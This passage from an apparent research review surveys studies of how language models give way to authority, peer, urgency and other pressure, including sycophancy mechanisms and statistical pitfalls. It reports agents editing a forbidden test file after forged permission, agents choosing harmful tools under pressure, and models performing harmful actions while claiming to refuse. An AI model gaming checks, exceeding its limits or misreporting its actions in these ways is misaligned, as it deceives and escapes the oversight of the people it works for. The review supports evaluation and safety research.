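Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, looked for shared weaknesses more directly. They placed prompts on a 25-by-25 grid, with one axis for how indirectly a prompt makes its request and the other for how much authority it claims. An automated search repeatedly altered prompts and kept the one in each cell that drew the most harmful answer. Two language models scored the answers from 0 to 1, and a cell counted as a failure if its score exceeded 0.5.

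They compared five models from three developers using the Jaccard index, which measures the overlap between two sets. It divides the number of cells that appear in both sets by the number that appear in at least one:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The index ranges from 0 for two sets with nothing in common to 1 for two identical sets. If two models each failed in 100 cells and shared 60 of them, the index would be 60/140, or 0.43.

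The published overlap values range from 0.48 to 0.69. The highest is between Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which come from different companies. The three Anthropic models in the test (Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6) overlapped no more with one another than with the other two models.

However, these values compare all the cells for which the search had stored a prompt, including cells where the model's answer was not harmful enough to count as a failure, so they don't quite measure shared failures. Every search also used the same procedure, so some overlap would arise even if the models had quite different weaknesses.

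Munshi and colleagues also counted how many models failed in each cell, which is closer to the question:

| Models that failed in the cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cells | 64 | 43 | 28 | 30 | 28 |

The counts add up to 193 cells. Munshi and colleagues say that no model failed in another 296, which makes 489 and leaves 136 of the grid's 625 cells unexplained. If the counts in the table are right, the average model failed in 98.8 cells and the average pair shared 58.7. The typical overlap in failures is then

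58.7 / (98.8 + 98.8 − 58.7) ≈ 0.42

which is lower than any of the published values.

An overlap of 0.42 is still considerable. All five models failed in 28 cells. If their failures had been independent across the 193 cells where at least one model failed, all five would have failed together in about 7 cells at most. Some of the excess may come from cells that the search reaches more easily, but shared weakness is the more natural explanation for much of it.

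The grid can also make two models look more alike than they are. It records only two features of a prompt, so two models can fail in the same cell on requests for different kinds of harm. Larger cells would increase the overlap.

In their main experiment, Munshi and colleagues mapped three other models and emphasised how they differed. Llama 3 8B failed in 370 of the 394 cells that the search filled. GPT-OSS-20B failed in 146 of 227, mostly when requests were direct or claimed a great deal of authority. GPT-5 mini failed in none of its filled cells, but its average score was 0.47 and its maximum 0.50, so a failure threshold of 0.45 would have counted many of its cells as failures.

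### Agents with an impossible repair job

An agent can break a rule through its actions, whatever it says. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, all recent models. Each of seven programming tasks contained a real bug and an automatic test that contradicted the correct behaviour, so no correct repair could pass. The instructions forbade the agent to change the test file. The agent could repair the bug and stop, report the problem to a human, or cheat by editing the test. Zhang counted every edit to the test file, even if the agent later undid it.

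In all four conditions, a message explained to the agents that the test was contradictory and that editing it was out of scope. In one condition, they were told nothing more. In two others, they were also told that another agent had edited the test, and that the edit had either gone unpunished or been blocked as a violation. In the last, they were told that a person in charge had permitted the edit. This permission was forged and the agents could not verify it, so they should have kept to the original rule.

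Zhang also varied the instructions and tools. A strict prompt stated that the test files were off limits, while a prompt based on an existing benchmark told agents to stop if they found a flawed test. Some agents had to write each change as a formal patch, while others had open tools, including a command line and a text editor.

None of the three models edited the test in the 150 usable runs without forged permission. The table shows how many of the usable runs with forged permission included an edit.

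| Model | Strict prompt, patches | Strict prompt, open tools | Benchmark prompt, patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 0 of 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 7 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 5 |

Sol's 2 of 7 against Fable's 0 of 7 is very weak evidence that Sol yields to authority and Fable does not. If both models had the same underlying rate, chance would produce a split at least this uneven 46% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). The 95% confidence intervals are about 4% to 71% for Sol's rate and 0% to 41% for Fable's. With seven runs each, Sol would have needed at least five edits to differ significantly from Fable's zero. At Sol's observed rate, about 18 runs per model would have been enough.

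The evidence that forged permission has a general effect is better. Across all models and configurations, agents edited the test in 3 of 52 runs with the permission and 0 of 150 without it (p ≈ 0.016). This p-value still overstates the certainty, because the runs reuse the same seven tasks.

Authority and peer influence are hard to compare here because the strict prompt included an instruction never to treat another agent's behaviour as permission, but no equally specific warning about forged permission. Sol may have ignored its peers because of this instruction. The benchmark prompt lacked that instruction, and Sol didn't follow its peers there either, but only six of those runs were usable.

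Zhang also checked whether the agents seriously considered editing the test. With the strict prompt and open tools, Sol considered it in 5 of 7 runs with forged permission and in none of the 13 runs with a peer's example. Chance would rarely produce this difference (p ≈ 0.001), so Sol seems to treat the two cues differently under these instructions. We can't use this measure to judge whether Sol is more inclined than Fable to edit the test, because the companies reveal different amounts of their models' reasoning.

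The models differed most clearly in what they did instead of cheating. Under the strict prompt, Fable reported the problem to a human in all 53 usable runs, compared with 10 of 53 for Sol and 23 of 37 for Gemini. Wording also mattered. When the benchmark prompt told agents to stop at a flawed test, Fable reported it in only 6 of 28 runs. A score that counted only edits would miss these differences, but a company might care a great deal whether its agent reports an impossible task or stops without telling anyone.

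Five harder tasks produced 40 more usable runs and one more edit, which Zhang regards as consistent with Sol's response to forged authority. Zhang also let groups of three agents share a message board. The experimenters planted no messages urging the agents to break the rule, so this part of the study shows how agents shared information but doesn't test how they respond to peer pressure.

### Larger tests of agents under pressure

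*Beyond Goodhart's Law* reports many more trials and a fuller breakdown by type of pressure. The table shows each model's compliance rate in per cent, where higher is better. "Vagueness" means the request left the rules open to interpretation. The last column is the unweighted average across the four pressures.

| Model | No pressure | Authority | Urgency | Empathy | Vagueness | Mean under pressure |
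|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 99.2 | 78.5 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 62.1 | 75.4 | 81.2 | 86.5 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 40.2 | 62.5 | 71.4 | 48.3 | 55.6 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 96.0 | 42.8 | 59.3 | 61.5 | 52.4 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1 | 35.6 | 48.9 | 55.2 | 41.7 | 45.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.3 | 30.1 | 45.8 | 52.1 | 38.9 | 41.7 |

Authority was the most effective pressure against each of the six models. For four of them, the full order from most to least effective was authority, vagueness, urgency, empathy. GPT-5 and Qwen-3-8B had almost the same average under pressure, and their largest difference on any one pressure was 10 points, on appeals to empathy. The models come much closer to sharing one vulnerability profile at different levels than they do in the jailbreak results.

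The main exception is vagueness, which was the least effective pressure against GPT-4o but the second most effective against GPT-5. When instructions were vague, GPT-5 complied less often than the much smaller Qwen-3-8B. This result doesn't fit the explanation in *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, which suggests that smaller models struggle with vague instructions because they reason less well.

The software around a model can matter as much as the pressure. Under combined pressure, GPT-4o complied 72.1% of the time as a single agent but 38.5% of the time in a hierarchical team of agents. A compliance rate therefore describes a model in a particular system. The rate may also be hard to reproduce, since names such as "Claude-3.5" don't identify an exact version. The newest model in the table, GPT-5, came out in August 2025.

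*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller effects of pressure. The study gave 30 models from 2024 to 2026 a set of office tools and asked them to do something clearly wrong, such as filtering job applicants by sex. Each request appeared in five languages, either with no added pressure or with one of five types of pressure. When the instructions did not mention ethics, models took the harmful action in 12.3% of cases without pressure. Under the same instructions, the rate was 14.8% when the user invoked a superior, 15.1% when the user claimed prior approval, and 10.7% when the user said that other people did the same.

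The effects in *Beyond Goodhart's Law* may have been larger than these because the pressure was stronger. Bonás and colleagues added a single sentence to each request, whereas the strongest scenarios in *Beyond Goodhart's Law* were several paragraphs long and combined orders, deadlines and personal stakes. Telling models to consider ethics and refuse harmful requests had a larger effect than any of the single sentences, reducing the overall rate of harmful actions from 13.6% to 2.8%.

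These pooled rates can't show whether individual models had their own weak spots. They also depend heavily on three Qwen3 models and two Llama models, which account for 68% of the cases in which a model made a substantive tool call, meaning one that could change something and had meaningful inputs. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 made no such calls, so they have no failures to profile in this test.

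*Lumen-bench* shows a clear difference between models in how well their words match their actions. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B made substantive calls in a similar number of cases (1,603 and 1,815). But Llama 3.1 8B refused or objected while carrying out the harmful action in 38% of those cases, compared with 9% for Llama 3.3 70B. A tester who read only the replies would underestimate the harm done by Llama 3.1 8B much more. The exact percentages are uncertain, because a person who checked a sample agreed with only two-thirds of the cases that the judge placed in this category.

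*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave agents a choice between a safe tool and a harmful one. The instructions said that both would complete the task and warned against the harmful tool. The safe tool then returned errors, so the agent had to decide whether to persist with it or switch. Meanwhile, the test applied increasing pressure of one of six kinds, such as a shortage of time or money, or a threat to the agent's survival.

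All six kinds of pressure made agents more likely to choose the harmful tool, but model families differed in which kinds affected them most and in how quickly they gave way as the pressure increased. OpenAI's o3 was the least likely to choose the harmful tool, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most likely, choosing it in 79.0% of cases under pressure. A single score like this can hide differences in persistence, since one agent may switch at the first error and another only after retrying the safe tool many times.

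The name of the harmful tool also had a large effect on some models. OpenAI's o4-mini chose the tool 15.8% of the time when its name sounded dangerous and 59.3% of the time when the name sounded harmless, although the tool's function and the warnings about it stayed the same. A test that used only alarming names would therefore have made o4-mini look far safer than it was. Claude Sonnet 4 was also highly sensitive to the name. Sehwag and colleagues tested models from 2025, and the warnings may have more effect on newer ones.

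## Why does one model resist a pressure that another yields to?

Nobody can fully explain a particular model's profile yet, but there are four plausible reasons for the differences. A model may not know the answer well enough to keep it under pressure. Behaviours that look alike may come from separate internal mechanisms. One model may treat a cue as evidence, while another treats the same cue as an order or an attack. Post-training may also have rewarded yielding to some cues more than others.

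The strongest causal evidence concerns training, because researchers have retrained models on altered data and changed how often they gave way. Experiments that alter a model's internal activity suggest that different forms of sycophancy have separate mechanisms, but they do not show this for different types of pressure. The evidence that a model's knowledge affects its resistance is mostly correlational. Experiments show that cues such as job titles change models' answers, but researchers can only infer how a model interprets a cue from its behaviour or its written reasoning.

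### Answers that a model holds loosely

Whereas Pokharel and Agrawal sorted answers only into right and wrong, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured how firmly a model held each one. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of fairly small open models and read off the probability of each option. A model's lead is

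lead = log *p*(its own answer) − log *p*(the suggested answer)

A model's lead is the natural log of the ratio between the probability it gives its own answer and the probability it gives the suggested answer. A suggestion's push is the amount by which it reduces this lead, and the model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. For example, if a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.8 and the suggested answer 0.1, its lead is about 2.1, and a push of 1.5 won't change its answer. If the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.40, the lead is only 0.12, and the same push will change the answer.

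When the suggestion came in the same message as the question, the lead largely determined which answers changed. Between a model's loosest and firmest answers, the lead grew several times over, while the push varied by at most a factor of two or three. Post-training also multiplied the typical lead by 2 to 20, but changed accuracy much less on most question sets. A model can therefore flip less often than its predecessor while giving the user's claim just as much weight.

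A model that favors its answer over the alternatives by a smaller margin is more exposed to every pressure. Differences in this margin therefore explain why one model gives way more often overall, but not why two models have different weak spots.

Firmness also protected answers much less once the model had stated them. When the user replied "I think the answer is X", the instruction-tuned OLMo-2 models gave up all of the firmest fifth of their answers, whereas the Qwen2.5 models gave up only about a quarter of theirs. OLMo-2's leads grew over its training stages, but it also became more likely to abandon an answer after a bare objection, which missing knowledge can't explain.

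### Separate mechanisms for similar behaviour

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared three behaviours inside models. The first, sycophantic agreement, is repeating a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5. The second, genuine agreement, is repeating a true claim, such as 18 − 12 = 6. The third, sycophantic praise, is flattering the user, for instance by calling a professor brilliant for a simple sum.

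Their main data were arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple factual statements. To make sure the model knew the answers, they kept only the questions on which it clearly preferred the right answer and gave it in at least 40 of 50 attempts when no user had made a claim.

A language model processes text in layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers called activations. Vennemeyer and colleagues took the activations *h* at the end of each response and calculated a direction for each behaviour:

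*w* = mean of *h* with the behaviour − mean of *h* without it

They then checked whether the direction could identify the behaviour in other responses, and used cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) to measure how closely the directions for different behaviours aligned. In the early layers of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, sycophantic and genuine agreement had almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, although the two directions partly realigned from layer 30. Praise had a separate direction throughout, with a similarity below 0.2 to either kind of agreement. The same broad pattern appeared in Qwen3-4B, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

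Different directions don't prove that a model uses them separately, so the researchers also intervened. They added a multiple of one direction to the activations while the model was running, a technique known as steering:

*h*′ = *h* + α*w*

A positive α should strengthen the steered behaviour and a negative α should weaken it, and both did so in three of the models. Each cell of the table gives the change in the steered behaviour, followed by the largest change in either of the other two. Both figures are in percentage points, averaged over layers.

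| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

Vennemeyer and colleagues convincingly separate praise from agreement, but their separation of sycophantic from genuine agreement is less convincing. Before steering, the models already agreed with nearly all true claims and almost no false ones, so genuine agreement had little room to rise and sycophantic agreement had little room to fall. The researchers steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down, and a single "agree more" direction could have produced the same results.

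A harder test on questions about popular misconceptions largely avoids this problem. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its answers and with a true claim in 6.2%. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered agreement with misinformation to 45.3% and barely changed agreement with true claims. Steering towards genuine agreement raised agreement with true claims to 9.1% and agreement with misinformation by less than one percentage point. This is better evidence that sycophantic and genuine agreement are separate, though the effects are small and come from one model.

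Vennemeyer and colleagues also removed each behaviour's directions from the activations. Their method could then no longer detect that behaviour, while in later layers it could still detect the others. But sycophantic and genuine agreement differ only in whether the claim is true, so the directions may partly represent truth. They leave the relationship with honesty open. They also acknowledge that they studied only three behaviours, did not test praise realistically, and used only linear methods, which may miss other structure.

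These results explain how a model could flatter users less and still agree with their mistakes, but not why one model yields to consensus and another to authority. This is because the experiments separated forms of sycophancy and found much the same structure in every model.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, looked for different motives behind similar replies. They had Google's Gemma 2 9B play a warm and accommodating character, one who sought approval, one who avoided conflict, and a neutral one, all in the same 948 situations. After they subtracted the neutral character's activations, those of the other three separated perfectly. A language model that read only the replies identified the character 57.8% of the time from five options, including an openly anti-sycophantic one.

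Differences in wording could explain the perfect separation, since each character came with different written instructions and activations reflect the wording of a prompt. Jain and colleagues therefore repeated the test with no assigned characters, only situations designed to produce each motive, and could still tell the activations apart with 96.7% accuracy. But the situations also differed in wording, and the researchers accept that this could explain the result.

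Jain and colleagues added eight directions to the neutral character's activations and reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing a motive's directions, however, had less than 7% of the effect of disabling the whole layer. The three characters also relied on largely the same attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the text. The model therefore seems to represent the characters differently but produce their behaviour with many of the same components. They tested only one model and don't claim that it has real motives.

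### Different readings of the same cue

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested how four open models responded to peers' answers. Each model answered a question, saw the answers of six simulated peers without their reasons, and answered again. In the "split" condition, three peers chose the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one. The table gives percentages over 2,500 questions.

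| Model | Any change, all peers unsure | Right answer lost, peers split | Right answer lost, all peers wrong | Wrong answer corrected, peers split | Wrong answer corrected, all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.4 | 4.1 | 95.5 | 55.6 | 98.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0 | 17.8 | 79.6 | 44.0 | 59.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 44.3 | 51.7 | 61.3 | 24.4 | 39.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.1 | 10.5 | 18.4 | 3.2 | 5.0 |

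Qwen2.5 tended to follow its peers when they were unanimous, whether they were right or wrong. Mistral also abandoned most of its right answers when all the peers were wrong, but it abandoned nearly as many when they were split, so most of its failures look like instability. Gemma resisted wrong peers best, but it also rarely corrected its answers when the peers were right. Counting only the right answers lost would have made this stubbornness look like good judgement.

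Qu and colleagues found that models abandoned right answers more often when their peers were unanimously wrong than when their peers were split, by an average of 47 percentage points. Unanimous right peers raised the rate at which models corrected wrong answers by an average of only 19 points over split peers. Part of this gap comes from the design, since the split group already favoured the right answer. The questions that models first got wrong were probably harder too. Models followed unanimous wrong peers in 62.9% of cases and unanimous right peers in 51.5%, a much smaller gap.

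Qu and colleagues also gave some peers titles such as "research director". As the number of peers with titles rose from one to five, models moved towards the answer those peers supported about 30 points more often when it was right and 28 when it was wrong. But the peers without titles always supported the opposite answer, so the peers with titles also went from being outnumbered five to one to outnumbering the others five to one. These figures therefore combine the effect of authority with the effect of being in the majority.

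Giving a title to one member of a unanimous group is a cleaner test of a title's effect. With the title added, the share of right answers lost rose by 2.1 percentage points and the share of wrong answers corrected rose by 2.5, so titles still had a slight effect whether or not the advice was right. The effect was larger for Llama (5.6 and 8.7 points) and absent for Gemma, which suggests that titles influence the two models differently.

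A model might follow its peers because they are probably right or because it has learned to fit in. Psychologists call these informational and normative conformity. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) found signs of both in most of the six models it tested, and the effect of each social factor varied greatly between models. GPT-5.1 conformed more in a condition that involved evaluation, but not in one that added names.

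Some of this sensitivity comes from the original training text. Yao and colleagues compared models before and after later training on ten pairs of suggestions, such as a professor's claim and an unreliable stranger's. In 196 of 200 comparisons, the suggestion that influenced the model more before later training still did so afterward. Later training changed the size of the differences, giving a professor's word considerably more weight in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but not in Llama 3.1. Mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of a professor's recommendation, so some apparent deference may not involve interpreting the source.

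These experiments changed the cue and measured the answer, so they show that cues affect answers, but not whether a model treats a title as evidence or as an order. Transcripts can contain hints, as in Zhang's test of agents with forged permission, but a model's written reasoning may omit what determined its choice.

### What training rewarded

Developers usually train a language model on a large body of text, then on examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning), and then on pairs of preferred and rejected responses (preference training). Some add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Few developers release the training data and a copy of the model from each stage, so most of the evidence comes from small open models.

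Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, varied the preference training that follows fine-tuning in OLMo 3 7B. After fine-tuning, the model abandoned correct answers in 12% of cases when a user challenged them. The developers' original preference training raised the rate to 32%. Much of the data for that stage paired preferred responses from the large model Qwen3-32B with rejected ones from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B. Training on that part alone produced a rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small model's responses were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

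The study used only questions that every model answered correctly at first, so a lack of knowledge can't explain this difference. The training data also had no obvious examples of a model giving in to a user, since only 11 of roughly 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those rewarded sycophantic agreement.

The training method offers an explanation. If model *C* writes every preferred response and model *R* every rejected one, the reward that best accounts for the labels is

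reward(*y*) = log [*p*_C(*y*) / *p*_R(*y*)]

where each *p* is the probability that the model would write response *y*. Training therefore favours whatever *C* does more than *R*, including habits too faint to see in any single example. Qwen3-32B abandoned correct answers 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Across 15 models trained with different pairs of writers, the ratio of the writers' own rates, on a log scale, accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

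This is strong evidence that training data can cause the behaviour. But Blank and colleagues report an average over 11 kinds of challenge, so their result doesn't establish that training made a model weak against one pressure and strong against another.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, come closer to profiling models before and after training. They ran three tests on three open models at each stage, measuring how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pushback, agreed with the user's opinion, or protected the user's self-image. The entries are percentages, and higher values mean more sycophancy.

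| Model | Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Correct answers | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Opinions | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Self-image | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Correct answers | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| | Opinions | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| | Self-image | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |
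| SmolLM3 3B | Correct answers | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | Opinions | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | Self-image | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

(The first column shows the original text-trained models. SmolLM3 had an extra stage before fine-tuning, which accounts for most of its rise on opinions.)

The same training can change different kinds of sycophancy in opposite directions. Preference training made Tülu 3 abandon correct answers 5.8 points less often and agree with opinions 7.2 points more often. Yang, Zehr and colleagues conclude that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy, since most of it was present by the end of fine-tuning. But their comparison is observational, because each stage changes the data, method and amount of training together.

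That conclusion seems to conflict with Blank and colleagues' results for OLMo 3. The developers' preference training raised the model's rate of abandoned answers by 20 points in Blank and colleagues' test, but by only 3.3 in Yang, Zehr and colleagues' test. Blank and colleagues used short challenges to multiple-choice answers, while Yang, Zehr and colleagues used maths and medical questions, with rebuttals that escalated to justifications and citations. Perhaps preference training increased OLMo 3's vulnerability to bare contradiction much more than its vulnerability to argued rebuttals, but the questions and scoring also differed. In both tests, and in Yao and colleagues' test, Tülu 3 gave way slightly less after its original preference training.

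*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) also compares models before and after preference training. In OLMo 3.1 32B, this training raised the effect of a user's stated opinion from 19 to 42 points. The effect of ending a question with "right?" was 9 points in the base model and only 16 after preference training. None of the four open training pipelines in the study produced resistance to "right?", although recent frontier models do resist it. Their developers may have added a training step that the open pipelines lack, but outsiders can't identify it from the finished models.

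No study here has both deliberately varied a model's training and measured the effect on its resistance to a full set of pressures. A study using Blank and colleagues' method could do this with little extra work if it reported the retrained models' rates for each of the 11 challenges and also tested claims of authority and consensus.

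## How much of a measured profile is real?

Part of a measured profile is real, but usually less than a table of failure rates suggests. Small samples create apparent weak spots in models that have none, and a difference in how testers word or score two attacks can look like a difference between attack types. In a medical study, five kinds of persuasion worked about equally well on average, which is serious evidence against real differences between attack types. But at least one contrast among recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has held up on new test items.

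### How chance creates a weak spot

Suppose a model fails 10% of the time under each of eight attack types, so its true profile is flat. Testers who run 50 trials of each type should expect five failures per type, but the counts will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.1. The testers will naturally notice the highest count. If *F*(*k*) is the probability of at most *k* failures in 50 trials, the highest of the eight counts will average

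[1 − *F*(0)⁸] + [1 − *F*(1)⁸] + … + [1 − *F*(49)⁸] ≈ 8.2

In this example, all eight attacks are equally effective, but the highest apparent failure rate will average 16%. The lowest count will average 2.2, or 4%, so the "strongest" attack will seem almost four times as effective as the "weakest". In about 18% of such tests, at least one attack type will have an apparent failure rate of 20% or more.

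Two models with this same flat profile will also usually seem to have different weak spots. Ignoring ties, each model's highest count is equally likely to fall on any of the eight types, so both will fall on the same type only about one time in eight.

The number of trials needed to tell two failure rates apart depends on the gap between them. For true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with average *p̄*, the standard formula for each group is

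*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a rate of 10% from a rate of 20% takes about 199 trials per group. With 50 trials per group, testers would detect that difference only 29% of the time. Detecting a 20-point gap, between 10% and 30%, takes 62 trials per group, and detecting a 5-point gap, between 10% and 15%, takes 686.

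These figures are for a single comparison chosen in advance. Eight attack types make 28 pairs. A tester who compares every pair and applies the simplest correction for multiple testing needs about 400 trials per type to tell 10% from 20%.

### Testing for an interaction, then testing again

To check whether a weak spot is specific to one model, testers can compare the fit of two statistical models, as Sakib and colleagues did. The fuller of the two adds a term for each combination of language model and attack type:

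log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = baseline + model + attack type + (model × attack type)

If the added terms improve the fit by more than chance would, that is evidence of an interaction. The test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood, with (models − 1) × (attack types − 1) degrees of freedom. For the invented models A and B, with 100 trials per attack type, the statistic is 46 with 3 degrees of freedom, far above the threshold of 7.8. For C and D, whose failure rates differ by a constant factor of two, it is close to zero.

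Interactions are harder to detect than simple differences, because the estimate combines the noise of four cells instead of two. If an attack raises one model's failure rate from 10% to 20% and leaves another's at 10%, detecting the interaction takes roughly 340 trials per cell. Reusing a question also adds less information than asking a new one, so Yang and colleagues grouped their 18,631 conversations into 171 clusters of related items.

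Even a significant weak spot will probably look worse than it is if the testers picked it because it stood out. They can correct for this by naming the weak spot, then measuring it again on new items. In the flat example, the apparent 16% would fall to 10% on average.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran such a check. They asked eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to judge the behaviour in 240 short moral stories, then replied with one of several messages. Some messages stated the opposite verdict, while others disputed the model's answer without giving a verdict of their own. Each conversation had a matching control that asked again without the message. The table shows how many percentage points each message added to the rate of changed verdicts.

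| Model | Opposite opinion, fairly confident | Dispute, mildly worded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Huang and Zhang ranked ten of the models by how readily they yielded to each message, then compared the rankings using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The rankings for the three stated opinions agreed closely (0.82 on average), as did those for the three polite disputes (0.88). But the correlation between an opinion ranking and a dispute ranking averaged −0.01, so knowing which models yielded to a stated opinion barely helped predict which would yield to a dispute.

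The researchers chose their main tests after a first look at the data, so they repeated the comparison on 80 new stories with reworded messages. The gap between within-family and cross-family correlations fell from 0.86 to 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.78), which is still large.

This is the best evidence so far that recent models have different profiles, but it has two limits. The stories have no answer key, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily a mistake. The answer format also matters, because the two families' rankings of the models were more similar when the models had to answer yes or no than when they replied freely.

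On harder arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers when asked again with no pushback. A test without this control would have counted those changes as failures under pressure.

### When can two success rates be compared?

More trials reduce noise, but they don't make unlike quantities comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the standard one. The new treatment could look better because its patients had less time to die, and enrolling more patients wouldn't correct that.

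The paper argues that an attack success rate is an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker might make, the attacker's resources, and how the testers combine repeated attempts. Comparing two rates can support a claim about safety if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and the test measures both accurately (measurement validity). The same conditions apply to the columns of a vulnerability profile.

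The rule for combining attempts can matter even when the success rate per attempt is the same. In an experiment with 100 harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues raised a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. The average success rate on one attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities of individual prompts became much more varied. If every prompt succeeds 10% of the time, ten attempts will produce at least one success on about 65% of the prompts. If a tenth of the prompts always succeed and the rest never do, ten attempts will produce a success on 10% of them.

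*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found two measurement problems in SycEval, a widely cited sycophancy benchmark from 2025. One affects SycEval's finding that models give in more often when the user objects before the model answers than when the user objects afterwards (61.75% and 56.52% on maths questions). At the two weakest of SycEval's four levels of pressure, only the early objection named the answer the user wanted, so the comparison mixed the timing of the objection with the effect of suggesting an answer.

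Gupta and colleagues added the missing condition, a late objection that also names an answer. The table shows, in percentage points, how naming an answer and objecting early each changed the share of responses that matched the user's claim.

| Model and answer format | Naming an answer | Objecting early |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
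| Qwen3 4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, free text | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, free text | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

Naming an answer raised agreement in every case, by as much as 49.5 points for Llama's free-text answers to the weakest objection. With naming held constant, timing had the opposite effect to the one SycEval reported in three of the five cases. These results show that SycEval's design could not isolate the effect of timing. How much of SycEval's original gap came from naming can't be determined from these small open models, because SycEval tested commercial ones.

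The other problem was an instruction about answer format, which benchmarks add so that a program can grade replies. Moving it from the user's objection to the original question raised the rate at which Qwen2.5 3B gave in by 19.0 points and lowered Qwen3 4B's rate by 7.8 points. The difference between the two shifts was significant (p = 0.0059), but both models were tested on the same small set of 36 questions, and the instruction's wording also changed slightly. In free-text answers, moving an identical instruction lowered Llama's rate by 5.1 points and had no detectable effect on Qwen3 4B.

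This directly threatens claims about profiles, because a template detail that affects models differently will itself produce an interaction. If that detail varied between attack types, the statistical test described above would wrongly count the interaction as a difference in vulnerability.

### What does "authority" mean?

Studies may also use the same name for quite different messages. "Authority" means a user's claim of expertise in one study, a flat contradiction in another and an executive's permission in a third, and results vary accordingly.

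Medical and safety tests widen the range. In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026), Xiao, Tian and colleagues had a senior doctor dispute a model's correct diagnosis over three turns. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026), a claimed senior authority told models acting as safety reviewers that harmful material was safe.

| Study | What "authority" refers to | Result |
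|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The user claims to be an expert | Least effective of eight messages on most models |
| Pokharel and Agrawal | The user says the answer is wrong | Most effective of four against GPT-5.4 mini |
| *Beyond Goodhart's Law* | An executive permits the violation | Most effective of four against all six models |
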